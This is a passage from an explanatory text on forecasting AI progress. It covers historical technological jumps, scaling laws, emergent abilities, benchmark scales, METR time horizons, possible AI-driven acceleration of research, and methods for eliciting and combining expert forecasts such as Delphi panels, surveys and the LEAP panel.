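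|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About 350 |
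| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| New superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. That is more like an upper limit than a base rate, because the group sought out abrupt cases. Four of the ten events also concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The size of a jump depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for the accelerating growth of warships.

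Turning these results into a probability is harder still. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that large, robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which implies a 1% chance of one over a decade. It also reports that such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, which implies a 13% chance over a decade for a technology with one new data point a year. The estimates differ because some trends cover thousands of years but have very few measurements, and neither estimate is clearly the right one for AI.

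Measuring jumps in years also makes them rarer in fast-moving fields. For a technology that gains 0.4 a year on the logarithmic scale, a 10-year jump is a 55-fold improvement. A sudden 20-fold improvement would count as only 7.5 years, so AI Impacts would not have recorded it, even though it would surprise almost everyone who uses the technology.

Jumps of this size appear to conflict with Farmer and Lafond's model. If K is 0.2, a 10-year jump in the same technology is 20 standard deviations from the forecast, which should never happen. Yet they found little sign of unusually large shocks in their data when they looked. This is partly because they studied unit costs, while most of AI Impacts' jumps were in a single feature, such as size or speed. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives but were not clearly cheaper per unit of energy. Builders can also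 push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired shells about 40 kilometres high, but the shells were small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

Grace found that trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the growth rate. The growth rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. This pattern is based on a quick look at the data, and Grace says it needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also consider that the trend may be faster afterwards.

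The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess programs never jumped more than 10 years ahead of their trend. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition much more accurate in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was based on just two years of earlier results.

Some jumps happened because a steady trend crossed a threshold. Aircraft became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. When one could, in 1919, it was already about four times as fast as the best liners. Missiles were similar, since a rocket has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent. Grace argues that someone who tracked rocket speeds separately from aircraft speeds could have predicted the 1957 jump.

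The same thing can happen in AI when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right and can't correct its errors. It would complete the proof 0.5% of the time at 90% accuracy per step, 8% at 95%, and 61% at 99%. A forecaster who recorded only finished proofs would see almost none and then a sudden leap. Measuring accuracy on single steps would have revealed the improvement earlier.

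## Extrapolating AI capability from compute, benchmarks and task length

A language model's error in predicting the next word of a text is the closest equivalent to accuracy on the single steps of a proof. Developers can forecast this error from the computing power, or *compute*, that they plan to use for training. Predicting what a model with a given error will be able to do is much harder, so many forecasters extrapolate test results directly.

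### Scaling laws

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power of compute:

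L = (F₀ / F)^0.05

L is the loss, F is the compute used in training and F₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Each further 11% reduction takes ten times as much compute again. Some of the trends in the paper held while the inputs grew more than ten-million-fold.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

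L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/T^0.28

N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with infinite parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and they tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher.

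| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from the formula | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 60% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 67.5% |

The smaller model was better. A developer who had followed the 2020 advice would have wasted compute, because a scaling law describes only the training recipes its authors tried, and a better one may exist. The table also shows that one can infer little about a model's abilities from its loss without other data. The loss fell by less than 3%, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose by 7.5 points.

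OpenAI made the best-known advance prediction of this kind. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve to small models trained with about 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the curve to accurately predict the model's final loss on a body of private code.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's coding skill, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with about 1,000 times less compute, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were close for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

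The report also describes a test on which extrapolation failed. Models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse, so a forecaster would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it got nearly every question right.

People outside the company could not have made either successful prediction, because they had no access to the small models and didn't know how much compute GPT-4 would use.

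### From lower loss to new abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some skills can't be forecast from smaller models. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost nothing right on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but performance rose sharply at that size. In Google's LaMDA models, the rise came only at 68 billion parameters, with about five times as much training compute. A forecaster who applied one model family's threshold to the other would have got the date wrong.

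Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps in ability as models grow came mostly from the way researchers scored the tests. For example, one wrong digit makes a whole addition answer count as wrong. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With larger test sets, they found that even small models did slightly better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

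This explains many of the jumps, but it only partly helps a forecaster. A customer who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from a nearly correct one. A forecaster also needs a measure that gives partial credit before the jump, and such a measure is easier to find once you know which ability appeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that, even with smoother scoring, performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain value.

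Forecasting a model's score on a multiple-choice test also requires forecasting the probabilities it will give the wrong answers, as Schaeffer and another group of colleagues explained in 2024. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%. After more training, the figures are 40% and 45%. The model now chooses the wrong answer, even though it gives the right one a higher probability than before.

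Later short-range extrapolations have had some success. Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) extrapolated results on a hard subset of BIG-Bench to models with ten times as much compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score but 18 for individual tasks, since unexpected rises and falls partly cancel out in an average. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta predicted the probability of correct answers from compute, then the test score from that probability. This method slightly underestimated the largest model's score on a science exam.

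In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict sudden jumps in ability before they occur. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. By measuring how the amount of extra training shifted the jump, they could in the best cases predict it in models with up to four times as much compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the method gives about a year's warning at most, and only for abilities that someone has already thought to test.

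### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is informative for only a few years. GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models get almost everything right on older tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale that covers both older and recent models. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, the shared test B lets researchers compare the two models and the difficulty of A and C.

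Their formula is the logistic curve, applied to capability instead of time:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α is larger when the questions are closer in difficulty, so scores rise faster once models reach that level. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

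The fit uses no release dates, yet the capability of the best models has risen in roughly a straight line since 2023, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 4 and the best model now scores 10%. Reaching 90% requires capability to rise by 2 ln 9 / 4, or 1.10 units, which takes about two years at the current rate.

| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Score |
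|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.10 | 1% |
| 0 | −0.55 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 90% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 99% |

Someone with only the first two scores might add another nine points and expect 19% in year 1, when the model will score 50%. The two-year climb also fits Sarma and colleagues' remark that leading benchmarks often saturate, with models reaching the top of the scale, within two years of release. Across the trend's confidence interval, the climb takes between 1.6 and 2.4 years. Changing the slope to 2 has a larger effect, lengthening the climb to four years.

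A benchmark's slope and difficulty are hardest to estimate when it is new and every model scores close to zero, just as the ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate from early data. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If so, forecasts based on it will tend to give dates that are too late.

#### Compute or better methods?

Researchers can also use the scale to separate the contributions of compute and training methods to progress. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and found that capability rises by about 0.39 units when compute grows tenfold. They then estimated that, with compute held constant, better training methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, although the data were consistent with anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

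If that central estimate is right, better methods account for a little over half of the yearly 0.55. The remaining 0.25 would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate. With that split, if companies stopped increasing compute, the trend would slow to about 0.3 units a year, and the climb from 10% to 90% would take 3.7 years instead of two. The trend might slow further, since researchers also need compute to find better methods.

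#### What a single number hides

No single number fully describes a model. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's models did the reverse. By late 2026 the gap between skills had become important at the top of the scale. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with different units. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these scores:

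| Model | All benchmarks | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

A forecast of the overall index would not have shown which company's model would be better at writing software, and it would also have been a poor guide to ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

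### Measuring tasks in human working time

A capability of 2.65 means little to most people. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced a more intuitive unit in March 2025. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

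1. **Timing people.** Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. **Testing the model.** The model gets tools for writing and running code, and attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers check for cheating.
3. **Fitting a curve.** METR estimates how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
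4. **Reading off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in step 3 is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and METR estimates a and b for each model. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. If a is 4.83 and b is 0.7, that is about two hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes, so the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

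The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't guarantee success on any one task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee may finish a two-hour task in much less time.

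#### How fast the horizon has grown

Estimates of the doubling time depend on which years and tasks they include. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, the estimate for the period since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. In January 2026 the longest horizon on METR's chart was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The table shows what each doubling time implies a year after that.

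| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year, from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 3.3-fold | 17 hours |
| 185 days | 3.9-fold | 20 hours |
| 135 days | 6.5-fold | 33 hours |
| 109 days | 10-fold | 51 hours |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 86 hours |

All five forecasts extrapolate the same kind of data exponentially, but the highest is five times the lowest. The choice of period therefore deserves as much attention as the error bars that the random-walk formula would give.

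The outcome was near the middle of the range of extrapolations. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a time horizon of about one working week, and that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If a week means 40 hours, extrapolating the long-run trend gave less than half the reported horizon, and extrapolating the fastest trend gave twice the reported horizon. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again by then.

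#### How precise the measurements are

METR has had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough to measure recent models. Most of the tasks behind its original results took people eight hours or less, according to a February progress report (METR, 2026). When a model completes nearly all of them, the estimate of the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time depends on only a few long tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, that estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), a METR researcher explained this figure and had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

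METR's test also has so few long tasks that companies can influence the result, even unintentionally. According to the essay *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so completing one or two more raised the horizon considerably. Many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which companies were already training their models to do. The horizon may therefore have grown faster than it would have on tasks that companies weren't training for.

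*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-examined METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. It replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's formula.

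This weakens the claim that every doubling represents an equal amount of progress, and a forecaster should give less weight to the years when the best models, such as GPT-4 with its horizon of about 4 minutes, were crossing the flat stretch. However, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself, which is a pattern in the results, not an assumption of the method.

The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) traced such errors through the whole calculation. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that stretches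 all the horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which only METR has the data to check, it would understate the length of those tasks and make progress look slower than it was.

So the growth rate of task horizons is better established than any particular model's horizon. Forecasters can say with some confidence that horizons on this kind of task have been doubling every three to five months in recent years, but they shouldn't attach much importance to whether a model's horizon is 30 hours or 50.

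#### From tests to ordinary work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. In November, METR responded with a new set that includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

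The way companies train their models is one likely reason AI improves faster at work that can be checked quickly. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, works best where a program can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It works less well for tasks like choosing a research topic, where a bad choice may take a year to discover. Forecasters should therefore track the two kinds of work separately and expect the second to lag.

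In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the lag by comparing time horizons that others had extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are approximate because the companies measured different tasks in different ways, but differences in measurement alone can't explain a gap this large.

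If the gap were constant, the trend could still be used to forecast real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work inside OpenAI would lag the extrapolated trend by about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period for judging a growth rate, but if the gap keeps growing, forecasters won't be able to predict real work by adding a fixed delay to the trend in test results.

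### When the method or the pace of research changes

A fitted trend line could fail when forecasts matter most, either because researchers find a better method or because AI starts to speed up AI research.

#### A new method

Ho and colleagues tested the first possibility on a hard case. They extrapolated capability from the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released o1. This was the first widely used *reasoning model*, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Every model that later set a new record on their scale was a reasoning model, yet the extrapolation was only slightly too low over the following year.

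The error might have been serious over a longer period. When the researchers allowed the trend one change in slope, the best fit put it in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. Someone who extended the slower line would have been about 0.34 units too low after one year and 1.0 too low after three, which is almost the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimated change came several months before o1, so reasoning models may not fully explain it, or the data may be too noisy to date it exactly.

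Adjusting the trend line for an expected change doesn't always improve a forecast. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw good arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, raised the long-run trend a little in case progress had accelerated, and gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, though the confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

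Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. But in simulations with no change, it also reported one 38% of the time on average. If there is a 10% chance that progress has really accelerated, and the method never misses a real case, its alarms would be right about 23% of the time (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38)). A forecaster who gets an alarm therefore has reason to look for other evidence before making a new forecast.

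#### AI that speeds up AI research

The evidence on the second possibility is mixed. Google DeepMind keeps an internal index of its models' capabilities. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate, except that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend in October. The company attributed the higher score to more compute and organisational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI had automated some parts of research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

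One model above the line is weak evidence either way. It could be a lucky result, a one-off gain from a larger budget, or the first point on a steeper line, and only later models can show which. Outsiders can't check the explanation without Google's data on compute. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that six weeks later the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI helping to improve its successors had been a major factor in the recent Gemini 4 models. The two statements are compatible if AI now does work that people used to do but the overall pace has changed little, or if the acceleration began after Argon.

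Evidence from Anthropic points more clearly to a speed-up. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November, which found that AI might be doubling the company's rate of progress. METR had seen far more internal information than outsiders usually do, but readers can't check most of it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the trend lines on METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that the points also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. That would still be a speed-up, but a smaller one. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

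The estimates for compute and training methods show roughly how such a speed-up would change a forecast. If AI doubled the rate at which methods improve, from 0.3 to 0.6 units a year, and compute kept growing as before, capability would rise by 0.85 units a year instead of 0.55. That is only about 1.5 times as fast, because faster AI research wouldn't speed up the construction of data centres. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, where the old trend would have predicted a score of 50% after a year, the new forecast would be 77%.

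A forecaster can allow for this by using several growth rates. For the benchmark that models now solve 10% of the time, the question might be whether the score will reach 80% within 18 months. The current trend gives 75%, so someone who extends it without error bars would answer no. The faster trend gives 95%, and the slower one, with compute frozen and methods still improving, gives 40%. If the current pace has a 70% chance, the faster one 20% and the slower one 10%, the probability of reaching 80% is at least 20%. Ordinary scatter around the current trend would raise that probability, because 75% is close to the threshold.

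## Eliciting and combining expert judgement

Forecasters have to use judgement to estimate how likely AI research is to speed up, because data on compute and benchmark scores can't show this. One forecaster might give a speed-up a 20% chance, and others will disagree. To use their estimates, someone has to collect them in a comparable form and then combine them.

### The Delphi method

When experts discuss a forecast around a table, the most senior or most talkative person can sway the rest. RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer made it widely known with RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), which used panels on six subjects, including automation and scientific breakthroughs. Panellists answered questionnaires by post and stayed anonymous to one another. The panel on breakthroughs went through four rounds:

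1. **Listing.** Panellists named inventions and discoveries that they thought were urgently needed and achievable within 50 years.
2. **Estimating.** Gordon and Helmer merged the answers into one list, and panellists estimated when each item was likely to happen.
3. **Feedback.** Panellists learned how the group had answered, and those who disagreed with the majority gave reasons.
4. **Revision.** Panellists considered the reasons and could change their estimates.

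Suppose five panellists estimate when an AI system will pass some test, and answer 2028, 2029, 2031, 2036 and 2050. The median is 2031. The panellist who said 2050 explains that the test involves laboratory work that can't be sped up, and the one who said 2028 points to a recent result that the others had missed. The panellists then revise their answers to 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035 and 2042. The median moves by only a year, but the gap between the earliest and latest answers shrinks from 22 years to 14.

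The gap may have narrowed because the panellists learned from each other's reasons, or because they conformed to the median. Their written reasons help to show which. For example, someone who shifts their forecast by eight years without mentioning any new argument has probably conformed.

The spread of answers also doesn't measure how uncertain each panellist is. Five people could all answer 2031 while each thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it will take until 2045. Organisers have to ask each panellist for a probability as well as a date to find this out.

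### Surveys of AI researchers

A Delphi study takes months and usually involves a few dozen people. A survey can reach thousands, but respondents answer once and don't see each other's reasons. The largest series of surveys on AI began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the third, which collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues.

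Most people invited to such surveys don't reply. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of 1,634 did in 2016, or about 21%. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found little difference between most of them. That is reassuring, but people with strong views about the future of AI may still have been keener to take part.

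The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The 2016 survey asked most participants when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the others the same about every *occupation*. A job consists of tasks, so the answers should be similar. Yet the combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. The gap was still 69 years in 2023. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of employers, customers and laws, although the question is about what machines could do.

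The form in which people are asked to answer also affects their forecasts. The surveys asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance within a fixed number of years. The second form tends to produce later dates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) describes an even larger effect in a 2023 survey on human extinction. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning.

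The date from a single survey question reflects the question's wording as much as what respondents expect of AI. Changes between surveys are more informative if the wording stays the same. On the question about tasks, the 50% date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Some of that change may come from who took part, because the 2023 survey drew participants from six publication venues instead of two.

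### Tournaments and the LEAP panel

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047, so respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Forecasting tournaments use questions that resolve sooner and rank people by accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators gave the name *superforecasters* to the most accurate 2% of participants in a tournament run by IARPA, the intelligence research agency that also funded FUSE.

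The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) combines a tournament with an expert survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. The panel started in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, with a new set of questions each month.

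The answer to most questions is a number that anyone can look up later, such as a benchmark score or the share of electricity that AI uses. Participants also explain their answers, and wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds. These explanations can show whether two people disagree about AI or have only read the question differently. The organisers plan to repeat many questions, which will show how the same people change their minds.

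### A question that did not ask for a probability

One question in the first round described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Experts forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported these forecasts of vote share as probabilities, stating that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

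The difference is easy to miss, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why it matters. In an example adapted from that post, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. The average vote for "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

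The organisers score this question by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 36%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. Neither answer matches the expert's probability of 23%. The expected vote share equals the probability only if the expert expects everyone on the panel to recognise what happened and vote accordingly.

Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted to answering as if the question had asked for the probability of rapid progress. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so readers can't convert the published figure into a probability.

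The organisers chose the odd design so that the answers could be scored, since people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes. They also argued that the flaw had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal called this a fair point and noted that the criticism covered only one of 18 questions. In early December 2025 the organisers corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. titotal recommends asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that can be scored.

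Bouchard, who first raised the problem, also objected that labelling a scenario "slow" when it includes a lot of progress may lead people to raise their own estimates. The correction doesn't address this. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened.

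The programming part of that scenario looks less bold now that leading models have a reported time horizon of about a working week. But the scenario could have influenced the answers even if it turns out to be realistic. To find out whether it did, the organisers would have to give different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. Murphy said that LEAP was running such tests.

### How one superforecaster approached driverless taxis

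LEAP also asked what percentage of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains his answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The question is about adoption, but the same steps work for questions about capability.

Mayland first checked what counted as ride-hailing and whether the engineering body that defines "Level 4" automation, the standard in the question, often changed its definition. A new definition could change the answer even if nothing changed on the roads.

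He then examined the baseline, an estimate by LEAP's organisers that driverless cars had provided 0.27% of trips in the last quarter of 2024. That figure covered only Waymo, which publishes good data. By 2027 the count might also have to include Tesla, Uber and others, which might publish less.

To estimate the growth rate, he looked at how other technologies had spread. Adoption often follows an S-curve, and he judged that driverless taxis were near the start of the steep part. Waymo's figures and an analysis by Goldman Sachs suggested that the number of trips was doubling every year.

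Next he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why, an exercise called a *pre-mortem*. It might have been too low because regulators were permissive and Tesla turned many existing cars into driverless taxis at once, or too high because an accident led to a crackdown. A single year without growth would make a large difference, as the table shows.

| Last quarter of | Doubles every year | One flat year, then doubles | Triples every year |
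|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2025 | 0.54% | 0.27% | 0.81% |
| 2026 | 1.1% | 0.54% | 2.4% |
| 2027 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| 2030 | 17.3% | 8.6% | Over 100% |

Mayland's answers were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which assume the share doubles every year. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, which requires it to triple every year. Mayland thought the experts had paid too little attention to the work of building cars and getting permission in one city after another.

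The share can't keep tripling until 2030, because it would pass 100%. The experts' median for 2030 was only 20%, close to Mayland's figure, while the superforecasters' was 8%. Mayland and the experts therefore disagreed mainly about when the fast growth would come. His 2030 figure may also be slightly high for someone who expects an S-curve, since a logistic curve with the same start and a ceiling of 100% gives about 15%.

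### Combining several forecasts

Suppose three people give a new capability a 5%, 20% and 50% chance of arriving by some deadline. The mean is 25% and the median is 20%. Another method averages the *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds here are 1/19, 1/4 and 1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

(1/19 × 1/4 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.236

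Converting back to a probability gives 0.236 / 1.236, or 19%. The three methods give similar results here, but very different ones if one person gives a more extreme answer.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 50% | 25% | 20% | 19% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 50% | 23% | 20% | 6% |
| 5%, 20%, 90% | 38% | 20% | 33% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer forecasts are, which is useful if somebody has misread the question. A single forecast of 0.1% can lower the geometric mean a lot. That makes sense if the forecaster has found a rule that almost excludes the event, but not if they just meant "unlikely".

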